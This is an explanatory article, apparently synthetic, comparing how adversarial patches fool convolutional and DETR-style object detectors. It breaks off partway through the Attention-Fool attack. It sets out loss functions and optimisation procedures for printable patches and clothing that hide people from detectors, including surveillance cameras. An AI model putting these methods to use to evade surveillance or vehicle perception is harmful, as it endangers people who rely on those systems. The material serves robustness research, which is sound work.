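# Adversarial patches against transformer-based and convolutional object detectors

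## What object detectors do and what an adversarial patch is

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a computer vision model fail. The attacker may add it digitally or print it as a sticker or poster. Object detectors, the models that locate and name the things in a picture, are an obvious target because cars, surveillance cameras and robots rely on them. Convolutional detectors such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN score many candidate boxes and, in most versions, delete the duplicates. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, the DEtection TRansformer. DETR-style detectors use attention to turn a small, fixed set of learned vectors into predictions. It is not obvious which design a patch should fool more easily. Attention lets every part of an image influence every other part,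 which gives the detector more context but may also let a patch affect detections farther away.

### Boxes, overlap and scores

A detector takes an image and returns a list. Each entry has four numbers for the position and size of a rectangle, a class label such as "person" or "bus", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers mostly train and test detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Its 2017 edition has 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images, with about seven labelled objects per image.

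A predicted box almost never coincides exactly with the box that a human annotator drew, so scoring needs a measure of overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two boxes share by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A prediction is a true positive if its class is right and its intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled object's box reaches a chosen threshold. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. The shifted box would pass at a threshold of 0.5 and fail at 0.75. A prediction that matches no labelled object is a false positive, and so is a second box on the same object. A labelled object without a matching prediction is a false negative.

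Anyone who deploys a detector also sets a confidence threshold and discards the boxes that score below it. Raising this threshold usually raises precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) and lowers recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds). Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off for one class as the area under the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes and, on COCO, over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Papers usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, use "AP" for a single IoU threshold and "mAP" for the average over several, but many detector papers use "AP" for the COCO average.

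mAP can understate the effect of a patch attack because it depends on how the detector ranks its boxes, not on the scores themselves. If a patch halved every score across a whole test set, the ranking and the mAP would stay the same, but a system with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would lose practically every object. Phantom boxes also lower mAP only slightly as long as they rank below the real detections, even if they exceed the operating threshold. Many attack papers therefore report an attack success rate as well, but each uses its own definition of success. One attack in Nguyen and colleagues' survey succeeds only if it suppresses all the boxes in an image, which is a much stricter test than counting individual missed objects. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026), a study of edits to a YOLO model, points out that AP figures are comparable only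 when the images and inference settings are identical, and that custom metrics can differ from the official COCO metrics of the same name.

### One image through a convolutional detector

A convolution computes each output value from a small window of its input and applies the same weights at every position. Many stacked convolutions form a backbone, the network that turns the image into a coarse grid of feature vectors called a feature map. Each feature vector depends on a limited part of the image, called its receptive field, which grows with the number of layers.

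In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), the backbone reduces a photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels to a map of about 60 by 40 cells. A small network slides over this map, taking in 3 by 3 cells at a time. With the larger of the paper's two backbones, this corresponds to a window 228 pixels wide in the image. At each position, the network uses nine reference boxes, called anchors, which combine three sizes with three aspect ratios. For each anchor, it outputs a score for the presence of any object and a correction to the box's position and size. This produces roughly 20,000 candidate boxes for one photograph.

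Many of the proposed boxes lie on the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this on the remaining boxes. At a threshold of 0.7, this leaves about 2,000 proposals. The best 300 go to a classification network, which assigns classes and refines the boxes, and NMS then removes the remaining duplicates.

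YOLO leaves out the proposal step. *You Only Look Once* (2015) divides the image into a grid and has each cell predict boxes. Each box has a confidence, defined as the probability of an object multiplied by the expected IoU. Multiplying this confidence by the cell's class probabilities gives the box a score for each class. According to *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023), the original version had a 7 by 7 grid with two boxes per cell, or 98 boxes in all, and 20 classes.

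The duplicates come from training. Ren and colleagues count an anchor as a positive example whenever its IoU with a labelled object exceeds 0.7, and several anchors can meet that condition for the same object. The network therefore learns to output many boxes for one dog, and NMS removes the extras afterwards.

### One image through DETR

DETR also starts with a backbone, which in the standard version is a convolutional network called ResNet-50. The backbone shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32, so an image of 800 by 1,216 pixels becomes a map of 25 by 38 cells. Each cell holds a vector of 2,048 numbers, which a further convolution reduces to 256. The model then flattens the map into a sequence of 950 vectors, called tokens. Flattening loses the layout of the image, so the model adds a positional encoding to each token, a fixed pattern of numbers that marks its cell's position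 in the map.

The encoder, a stack of six layers, lets these tokens exchange information through attention. Learned matrices turn each token into a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of all the values, and the weights depend on how well its query matches each key:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d'}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d'}\right)},\qquad z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

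Here $d'$ is the length of the query and key vectors. It equals 32 in DETR, because each layer divides the 256 dimensions among eight such computations, called heads, that run side by side. In matrix notation, the same formula is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d'})\,V$. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* that without the division by $\sqrt{d'}$, the products of long vectors can grow so large that the softmax function saturates and its gradients almost vanish.

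The weights for any one query add up to 1, so one token's weight can rise only if others fall. Suppose three tokens have scaled products of 2, 1 and 0 with some query. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights depend exponentially on the products, raising the last token's product to 5 increases its weight to 0.94 and leaves 0.06 for the other two.

This is dense attention, in which every token is compared with every other token. With 950 tokens, each head in each layer makes about 900,000 comparisons, and a single layer lets any cell affect any other. When Carion and colleagues removed the encoder, accuracy fell by 3.9 points of AP overall and by 6.0 points on large objects.

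The decoder also has six layers and starts from 100 object queries. These are learned vectors, the same for every image, and each is a slot for one possible detection. They are distinct from the query vectors in the formula above. In each layer, the object queries first attend to one another. Then, in cross-attention, they supply the $q$ vectors while the encoded image tokens supply the $k$ and $v$ vectors, so each slot collects information about the image. Carion and colleagues found that decoder attention is fairly local and falls mostly on the extremities of objects, such as heads and legs. They suspect that the encoder has already separated the objects.

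Finally, a small network converts each of the 100 vectors into a box and a probability for every class, including an extra class for "no object". Most vectors end up in that class because few images contain close to 100 objects. DETR can report at most 100 objects per image. In a stress test with many copies of one object on a grid, it found every copy when there were up to about 50, but only 30 on average when all 100 cells were full.

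When a slot's most likely class is "no object", the original paper's AP evaluation replaces it with the second most likely class and its low score, which adds about 2 points compared with dropping the slot. A slot that produces no detection in normal use can therefore still contribute a box to the published AP.

### Set prediction and one-to-one matching

DETR needs no NMS because of the way it learns. Carion and colleagues treat detection as set prediction: the model outputs a set of boxes in no particular order, and training pairs each labelled object with exactly one of them. For an object with class $c$ and box $b$, the cost of pairing it with prediction $j$ is

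$$\mathrm{cost}=-\hat p_j(c)+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{box}}(b,\hat b_j)$$

where $\hat p_j(c)$ is the probability that prediction $j$ gives to the right class. The box loss adds the absolute differences between the coordinates, with weight 5, to a loss derived from IoU, with weight 2. Absolute differences alone would penalise large boxes more than small ones for the same relative error, and the IoU term does not depend on scale.

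Take an image with a dog and a bicycle, and a miniature DETR with three slots. The numbers are invented.

| Prediction | Probability of dog | Probability of bicycle | Box loss to dog | Box loss to bicycle | Cost as dog | Cost as bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5.0 | −0.70 | 4.95 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 4.8 | −0.50 | 4.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 5.1 | 0.4 | 5.00 | −0.20 |

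The two objects can be assigned to different predictions in six ways. Pairing A with the dog and C with the bicycle gives the lowest total matching cost, −0.90. Using B for the dog instead gives −0.70, and the other four combinations give 4 or more. With 100 slots there are too many combinations to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, efficiently finds the one with the lowest total.

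B is now left over, so its target is "no object", even though it put a good box on the dog. The training loss falls when A and C give their classes higher probabilities and draw tighter boxes, and it rises when B gives "no object" a lower probability. Because empty slots far outnumber objects, their term in the loss has only a tenth of the weight. A convolutional detector trained in the usual way would have treated both A and B as correct.

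B can avoid duplicating A's detection only if it receives information about A, which it gets through attention among the object queries. Carion and colleagues tested this by applying NMS to the predictions after each decoder layer. NMS improved AP after the first layer, where the slots have not yet exchanged information. The benefit shrank with depth, and at the last layers NMS slightly lowered AP by deleting correct boxes. The matching happens only in training. In use, the model runs once and outputs the final list of detections.

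### Convolutions on both sides

Comparing YOLO with DETR means comparing two detection designs, one that scores many local candidates and one that uses a few queries that attend to the whole image. It isn't a clean comparison of convolutions with transformers, because DETR also relies on convolutions. Of the original DETR's 41.3 million parameters, 23.5 million are in its convolutional ResNet-50 backbone, and the model reached 36.7 AP even without its transformer encoder, compared with 40.6 with all six encoder layers. The backbone processes a patch's pixels before any attention layer does, so the patch might disrupt detection in the backbone, in the attention layers, or in both.

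When the transformer-based DETR appeared, it matched a strengthened Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector of similar size, on clean images. Both scored 42.0 on COCO, but DETR was better on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) and worse on small ones (20.5 against 26.6). This difference also affects how patch results should be interpreted, since the size of the target can favour one model before any attack begins.

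Later models have changed most of DETR's original parts. Deformable DETR replaced dense attention with deformable attention, in which each token attends to only a few sampled points. DINO improved the starting values of the object queries and added noisy copies of the labelled boxes as extra queries during training. RT-DETR made the design fast enough for video by using a hybrid encoder, which handles interactions within one image scale separately from those between scales. RF-DETR (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) replaces the convolutional backbone with a pretrained vision transformer, DINOv2 (unrelated to the detector DINO), and lets users reduce the number of queries after training. Its largest version scored 60.1 AP on COCO, and the paper describes it as the first real-time detector above 60.

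The newest YOLO, which Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, is a convolutional detector that trains one of its two output branches with one-to-one matching and can run without NMS. They write that most convolutional detectors still use NMS, but a detector that runs without it is no longer necessarily a transformer.

YOLO is the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry in 2026, according to Jocher and colleagues. They work for the company that develops it, but the claim is unsurprising. Among the DETR-style models, the real-time ones appear in applied work. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) tests two generations of RT-DETR alongside five of YOLO, and *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) includes RT-DETR and the related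 model D-FINE. Deformable DETR and DINO seem to be used mainly as research baselines and as sources of components for other models. For example, RF-DETR's decoder uses deformable cross-attention.

### The patch as an optimisation problem

Early adversarial examples changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) instead confined the change to one region and let the pixels there change by any amount. In the paper's demonstration, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When a printed sticker was placed beside the banana, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

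They looked for the patch $p$ that makes the following score as high as possible:

$$J(p)=\mathbb E_{x,t,l}\left(\log P_{\mathrm{target}}\left(A(p,x,l,t)\right)\right)$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{target}}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the class that the attacker wants, and $A(p,x,l,t)$ is the image $x$ after someone has transformed the patch by $t$ (a rotation or a change of scale, say) and pasted it at location $l$. The expectation $\mathbb E$ is an average over many images, transformations and locations. For a detector $f$, the attacker replaces the log-probability with a loss on the detector's output:

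$$p^{*}=\arg\min_p\;\mathbb E_{x,t,l}\left(\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}\left(f(A(p,x,l,t))\right)\right)$$

The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the patch's pixels change. The attacker starts with a patch of random colours, pastes it into a batch of images, runs the detector, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's pixels. The attacker then adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping its colour within the valid range, and repeats the process until the loss stops falling.

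Averaging over images produces a universal patch, which should work in scenes the attacker has never photographed. Averaging over transformations helps the patch keep working when distance, angle or light changes. For patches meant for print, Nguyen and colleagues describe extra penalties on colours that a printer cannot reproduce and on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Some studies omit part of the averaging. Lovisotto and colleagues, for example, optimise the patch for a given image at a location fixed in advance. This is easier for the attacker, and image-specific attacks are generally more effective than universal ones, so a success rate from one setting is a poor guide to success in the other.

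### Aims, positions and access

A hiding attack makes a detector miss objects that are present. Minimising its loss lowers the confidence of the boxes on those objects or, in a DETR-style detector, moves the relevant queries towards the no-object class. A fabrication attack makes the detector report objects that are absent, so its loss is designed to raise scores. Attackers can also try to make the detector find an object but mislabel it, which the survey by Nguyen and colleagues treats as a separate outcome.

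A patch's position matters as much as its aim. An on-object patch lies on its target, like a print on a person's shirt. Because it covers part of the target, some missed detections may be plain occlusion, so a fair test needs a control patch of the same size with harmless content. A remote patch does not touch its target. Brown and colleagues doubted that their classifier patch would affect a detector in this way. They expected the detector to label the patch itself a toaster, with no change to its detections elsewhere in the image. The receptive fields of convolutional detectors partly support that expectation, but dense attention gives reason to question it.

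Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the victim model's weights and gradients. An attacker without that access can optimise a patch on a surrogate model and hope it transfers to the victim. Using several surrogates at once tends to help. Nguyen and colleagues note that transfer between different detectors is hard, since models may rely on different features.

*Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) observes that most patch research has optimised its patches on convolutional detectors. Many of the available results for DETR-style models therefore come from patches transferred from convolutional detectors. When such a patch fails, the target model may be robust, or the patch may exploit features that the model does not use. A white-box attack on the target model can help distinguish these explanations.

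## How a patch hides objects from each kind of detector

A patch that fools a classifier may not fool a detector. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted Brown and colleagues' toaster patch into a photograph with several objects, and Faster R-CNN still recognised all of them. They attribute this to the number of targets, since a classifier makes only one prediction for the attacker to corrupt, while Faster R-CNN scores about 20,000 candidate regions. If the attacker suppressed the 300 that reach its second stage, others would take their place.

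The count is probably only part of the reason. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) argues that a patch can fool a classifier by adding one very convincing toaster that overrides everything else, because a classifier gives the whole image one label. A detector scores each candidate box separately, so a high toaster score in one corner doesn't lower the scores of the boxes on the banana, and nothing in the classifier patch's loss lowers them either.

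Liu and colleagues therefore attacked the detector's own training loss $L$, which covers both classes and box positions:

$$\hat P=\arg\max_P\;\mathbb E_{x,s}\left(L(A(x,s,P);\hat y,\hat B)\right)$$

Here $\hat y$ and $\hat B$ are the true classes and boxes, and $s$ is a shift of the patch within image $x$. On Pascal VOC 2007, a dataset with 20 classes, a patch of 40 by 40 pixels in the top left corner lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10 to 2.90, which the paper's text rounds down to 0. The text also gives an mAP of 0 for YOLO, down from 65.7, although the class scores in the paper's table average about 3.4. Not all of the drop comes from hidden objects, because wrong detections lower mAP in much the same way as misses. In one example, YOLO lost a bicycle and reported a sofa and a person instead, with a box the size of a dot.

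### Lowering the scores of candidate boxes

An attacker who only wants people to disappear can use a narrower loss. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres for a person to hold in front of the body, and optimised it on YOLOv2. This detector makes five predictions for every cell of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 416 by 416 pixels yields 845 candidates. Each candidate has an objectness score (the estimated probability that it contains any object at all) and a score for each class. The loss is

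$$L=\alpha L_{\mathrm{nps}}+\beta L_{\mathrm{tv}}+\max_k s_k$$

The first two terms favour printable colours and smooth transitions, and $s_k$ is the score of candidate $k$. Because the loss uses the maximum $s_k$, each training step lowers only the highest score in an image. Once that score drops below another candidate's, the next steps lower that one instead.

Thys and colleagues compared three choices of $s_k$ on photographs of pedestrians:

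| Patch | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Lowers the person-class score | 77.58 |
| Lowers objectness times class score | 39.31 |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46 |

Recall starts at 100% because the detector's output on the clean images is treated as the truth. Results with the noise patch show that covering part of the body accounts for only a little of the loss. Lowering the class score alone worked badly because it tended to make the detector classify the person as some other object. One patch made with the combined score looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

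Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, explain why suppressing a single candidate is not enough. Hundreds or thousands of candidates can overlap one object. If a patch defeats the best of them, NMS keeps the runner-up, whose score was already high. Their loss therefore covers all candidates at once:

$$L_{\mathrm{obj}}(P)=\mathbb E_{\theta,I}\sum_i\max\left(S_i+1,\,0\right)^2$$

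The average is over images $I$ and random transformations $\theta$. The scores $S_i$ are raw values, positive when the detector detects an object. A candidate with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, one with a score of 0 adds 1, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. Training therefore concentrates the patch's limited capacity on the candidates that could still produce a detection.

They placed such patches on people in COCO images and measured AP for the person class. A plain grey patch served as a control for occlusion.

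| Detector | No patch | Grey patch | Patch made for this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 10.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 17.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, single-scale features | 78.7 | 45.9 | 24.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, multi-scale features | 82.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 |

All four detectors lost most of their accuracy, but the grey patch alone caused more than half of the drop on both versions of Faster R-CNN, compared with under a third on the YOLO models. The last column doesn't show the lowest accuracy a patch can cause, since the patch made for YOLOv2 took the multi-scale Faster R-CNN down to 21.5, slightly lower than the patch made for that model did.

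Wu and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN by lowering only the first stage's objectness scores. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) warns that this may fail when a later stage decides the class. The figures above show that it can work, presumably because a region with low objectness never reaches the second stage.

The attack was less effective in the physical world. Sweatshirts printed with the YOLOv2 pattern hid their wearers from YOLOv2 about half the time. When the detector did find the wearer, it tended to draw several fragmented boxes, as one would expect if the patch had removed the best candidate boxes and left some poorer ones.

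More recent attacks often return to targeting a single candidate but choose it differently. *DePatch* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores each candidate by adding its objectness to three times its IoU with the true box, then lowers the objectness of the candidate with the highest score. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) and *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) use overlap alone and lower the confidence of whichever box fits the person best. With overlap alone, the loss could keep pushing down a well-placed box that is already below the threshold while a slightly worse one survives. But neighbouring boxes share most of their features, and in practice their confidences seem to fall together. The *AdvTiles* pattern evaded YOLOv5 in 97.5% of cases, compared with 12.8% for random camouflage, though it covers a whole outfit and is therefore much larger than an ordinary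 patch. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) instead lowers the confidence of all pedestrian candidates and also disrupts box positions and post-processing, on the grounds that any component left intact might compensate for the others.

Some apparent disappearances are only misplaced boxes. In their real-world tests, Cheng and colleagues count a frame as a success if the confidence or the IoU is below 0.5, and they acknowledge that their patch sometimes produces a person box in the wrong position. Huang and colleagues checked for this by varying the IoU threshold. Their clothing pattern, which also covers most of the body, had the same success rate on YOLOv2, 89.71%, at every threshold they tested from 0.1 to 0.5, so the detector had not kept badly placed boxes on those people. At a threshold of 0.9 the test is meaningless, because even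 a plain white patch counts as a success 98.86% of the time.

### The no-object class as the target

DETR has no anchors and no separate objectness score for an attacker to lower. To hide everything in an image, the attacker can instead raise the no-object probability $p_j(\varnothing)$ of every object query $j$, for instance by minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{hide}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{100}\log p_j(\varnothing)$$

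Each query's class probabilities add up to 1, so a query with a no-object probability of 0.9 can give "person" at most 0.1. Most queries detect no object even without the patch, and they add little to the loss. A query with a no-object probability of 0.99 adds 0.01, while one that has detected an object and has a no-object probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. The logarithm therefore concentrates the attack on the few queries that have detected objects, roughly as the cut-off does in Wu and colleagues' loss.

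Lovisotto and colleagues tested an output loss of this type, with the background class as its target, on four versions of DETR and 100 COCO images. Their patch measured 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, and was placed near the top left corner. It lowered the mAP of the standard ResNet-50 model from 53.00 to 34.91. On a variant whose feature map has twice the resolution, the mAP fell further, from 54.25 to 17.67. With the larger ResNet-101 backbone, the two versions lost similar amounts, with the standard one falling from 54.41 to 31.76 and the higher-resolution one from 56.74 to 34.71. A smaller patch of 48 by 48 pixels reduced the standard ResNet-50 model's mAP to 42.08.

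These drops are smaller than those in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but the attacks are hardly comparable. Lovisotto and colleagues used tiny patches that mostly did not touch the objects, and they optimised a new patch for each image. Adding a loss on the attention weights made all of these attacks stronger, so results from the output loss alone understate how much a patch can harm DETR. If Lovisotto and colleagues kept DETR's usual evaluation, which replaces each "no object" prediction with the second most likely class, mAP may also understate how many objects would vanish at a normal confidence threshold.

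Raising background scores can also hide people. In *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, a baseline attack called AdvPatch does this for all of DETR's outputs. The patch was only 0.13 times as tall as the person's box. When tested on five DETR-style models other than the one it was made on, it lowered their AP on pedestrian photographs by an average of 30 points, from about 80.

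Not every DETR-style detector has a no-object class. Deformable DETR and several later models score each class independently, and a query is empty when all its class scores are low. The attacker can then lower the person score directly, as with YOLO. Wang and colleagues do this with one best-overlap loss for YOLO, Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR and Conditional DETR (a variant that separates the content and position of each query). Attacks on the output therefore need to differ less between convolutional and transformer-based detectors than the architectures suggest.

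DETR has some additional outputs that an attacker can use. During training, it makes predictions after each decoder layer, and each set has its own loss. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) uses these intermediate losses in an attack on DETR. That attack changes the whole image slightly, so it provides little evidence about patches, but a patch attacker could use the same losses to suppress a detection before the last layer.

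### Whether a second query can take over

A convolutional detector with non-maximum suppression (NMS) already produces other high-scoring boxes for the same object, so if a patch suppresses the top box, the next one can replace it. In DETR, the second-best box normally has a very low score, because surplus queries receive information about stronger predictions through decoder self-attention and are trained to predict the no-object class.

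Suppose two queries cover the same dog, and a patch suppresses the one that would have detected it. If this happens in an early layer, the second query no longer receives the signal that kept its score low. It still has access to the dog's features through cross-attention, so its score may rise enough to detect the dog. If the first query is suppressed only at the very end, the second query's score is already low and no layers remain to raise it. If the patch instead corrupts the image features themselves, both queries are likely to fail because they use the same features.

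*Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* reports that each query tends to detect objects in its own part of the image, which limits how many others can replace a query that the patch suppresses. Published results on hiding objects from DETR mainly give mAP and success rates, not the scores of individual queries, so how often another query detects the object instead is still unknown.

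The following invented scores show the difference. There is one person in the image, and the confidence threshold is 0.5.

| Prediction | No patch | Patch that suppresses only the top prediction | Patch that suppresses all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional candidate 1 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Convolutional candidate 2 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Convolutional candidate 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
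| DETR query A | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| DETR query B | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| DETR query C | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Without a patch, NMS keeps candidate 1 and deletes the other two, while DETR reports query A. The first patch defeats candidate 1, but candidate 2 survives at 0.86 and the person stays visible. In DETR, query B rises from 0.04 to 0.71 and takes over. Had B stayed at 0.04, the same patch would have hidden the person. Only the second patch works in both detectors, because the condition for hiding is the same in both:

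$$\max_{k\in C}s_k<\tau$$

Here $C$ is the set of predictions that could become a detection of the person, $s_k$ is the score of prediction $k$ under attack, and $\tau$ is the threshold. For DETR, the attacker cannot identify $C$ from the clean image, because query B has a low score there. A loss over all queries solves this problem, since B enters the loss as soon as its score rises.

This contrast comes more from training and NMS than from attention itself. For example, the one-to-one branch of YOLO26 should produce few other high-scoring predictions for the same object, even though the detector is convolutional.

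### Whether more candidates make a detector safer

Cheng and colleagues found that their YOLO patches worked less well on Faster R-CNN and related models. They suggest that this is because R-CNN models produce many more boxes than YOLO, and each extra box is another chance to detect the object. If boxes failed independently, a patch that suppressed each one with a probability of 0.99 would hide an object with 3 boxes 97% of the time, but an object with 1,000 boxes only 0.004% of the time. But overlapping boxes draw on nearly the same features, so they probably tend to fail together. In the score maps that Wu and colleagues show for YOLOv2, the patch suppresses the whole area that corresponds to the person.

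Cheng and colleagues' results also count against the explanation. Their YOLOv2 patch left YOLOv2 with an AP of 20.06 and Faster R-CNN with 55.00, but they had optimised it only against YOLOv2. When they trained a patch on Faster R-CNN instead, that detector's AP fell to 22.88. YOLOv5 kept an AP of 40.32 under a patch trained on it, although it belongs to the family with fewer boxes. The older DPatch results also count against the explanation. In that work, YOLO used a 10 by 10 grid with two boxes per cell, giving 200 candidates, and Faster R-CNN had about 20,000, yet both detectors failed almost completely.

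Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN may still be harder to attack than one-stage detectors such as YOLO. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence for this and point to smaller receptive fields, which limit how far a local change can spread. That explanation does not depend on the number of boxes.

*DisPatch* (2025) reports that, without any defence, DETR resisted three patch attacks better than YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN did. Under the candidate argument, DETR should be the easiest of the three to evade, because it has only 100 queries and usually one confident query per object. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, optimised patches using only the scores that the attacked detector returned. They describe the suppression as strong on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and as substantial on YOLOS, a transformer that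 also predicts from a small fixed set of tokens.

Neither study varied the number of queries while holding the rest of the model constant. Researchers developed the three attacks in *DisPatch* against convolutional detectors, so DETR's advantage there may partly reflect attacks that suit it badly. Even so, a small number of candidates does not make a detector easy to evade. The number of candidates that can still detect the object once the patch is in place probably matters more, and it cannot be determined from the total number of boxes or queries.

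## How one patch captures attention across the whole image

Attention-Fool, an attack by Lovisotto and colleagues, is designed to make every token in an encoder layer direct most of its attention to the one token under the patch. Against the ResNet-101 version of DETR, a patch trained only with their output loss left an mAP of 31.76. When they added a loss on the encoder's attention, a patch of the same size in the same corner lowered the mAP to 2.07. Most of the objects that DETR then missed were far from the patch.

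### How much attention one token can take

The scaled products of queries and keys that go into the softmax are called logits. Suppose a query has the same logit for all $n$ tokens except the patch's token, whose logit is higher by $\Delta$. The patch's token then receives the weight

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n-1}$$

This weight reaches one half when $\Delta=\ln(n-1)$. DETR turns an 800 by 800 pixel image into a 25 by 25 grid of 625 tokens, so $\Delta$ must be $\ln 624$, about 6.4, for the patch's token to receive half the attention. For 99%, $\Delta$ must be $\ln(99\times 624)$, about 11.0. The higher-resolution versions of DETR use 2,500 tokens for the same image.

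| Lead of the patch's logit | Share of attention among 625 tokens | Share among 2,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 39% | 14% |
| 8 | 83% | 54% |
| 10 | 97% | 90% |
| 12 | 99.6% | 98.5% |

A finer feature map gives little protection, because the patch's softmax term grows exponentially with its lead, while the sum of the competing terms grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. With four times as many tokens, the patch needs a lead only about 1.4 higher to take the same share of attention.

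In practice, the logits are not all equal. A token on a dog usually has higher logits for other parts of the dog than for the background. If ten dog tokens lead the background by 5, the patch's token needs to lead it by about 7.6 to take half of the attention, slightly more than the 6.4 needed when all the other logits are equal.

When the patch's token has 99% of the weight, that attention head outputs roughly the patch token's value vector for every token. According to the equations of Carion and colleagues, each encoder layer adds the attention output to the token's existing features, so a token on the dog still holds what the backbone found there. But instead of the context that the head would have gathered from the rest of the image, the token receives a vector that the attacker has shaped.

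The added vector probably causes much of the harm, since a DETR trained without an encoder lacks this context and still detects most objects. The comparison is imperfect, because that model's decoder has learned to work directly on backbone features, while a standard DETR's decoder depends on the encoder's output.

### Why ordinary attacks mostly miss the attention weights

A patch can change a token's attention output $z_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$ in two ways. For a small change in the pixels, the product rule gives

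$$dz_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,dv_j+\sum_j v_j\,d\alpha_{ij}$$

The first sum is the effect of changing the values while the weights stay fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the weights. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the corresponding parts of the gradient in DETR and in two families of transformer image classifiers, ViT and DeiT. In most layers, the part that passes through the weights was about 20 times smaller than the part through the values. An attack that follows the gradient of an output loss therefore works mainly through the values, as if the weights were nearly constant.

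The softmax makes the gradient small when a patch token has little attention. The derivative of an attention weight with respect to its own logit is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the weight is one half and is close to zero at either end. A patch token that starts with an equal share among 625 tokens has a weight of 0.0016 and a derivative of about the same size. Raising its logit by 1 increases the weight only to 0.0043. The large gains come when its logit leads the others by about 4 to 8, but a gradient measures only the effect of the next small step. If one key already has nearly all of a query's attention, the softmax is saturated, and the derivatives for the other keys are tiny too.

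The factor of 20 is a median, and the actual factor varies by layer. For one image, the ratio of the weight part to the value part in DETR's encoder was 0.188 in the first layer, 0.034 in the third and 0.112 in the sixth. In the last layers of the smaller ViT models, the ratio averaged more than 0.4 over 100 images.

Weak gradients slow an ordinary attack more than they block it. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) optimised each patch for 10,000 steps using only a classification loss, and the patches still drew DeiT's attention away from the objects. The optimiser also matters. In Lovisotto and colleagues' tests on ViT-B, which classified 85.0% of clean images correctly, an ordinary 250-step attack reduced accuracy to 13.5%. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, reduced it to 3.1% without a loss term that targets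 attention.

### A loss on the logits

Attention-Fool avoids the softmax by acting on the logits. For one head in one layer, the attacker picks the token $i^*$ under the patch and maximises the average logit that all $n$ queries have with its key:

$$L_{\mathrm{att}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q_j\cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt{d'}}=\frac{\bar q\cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

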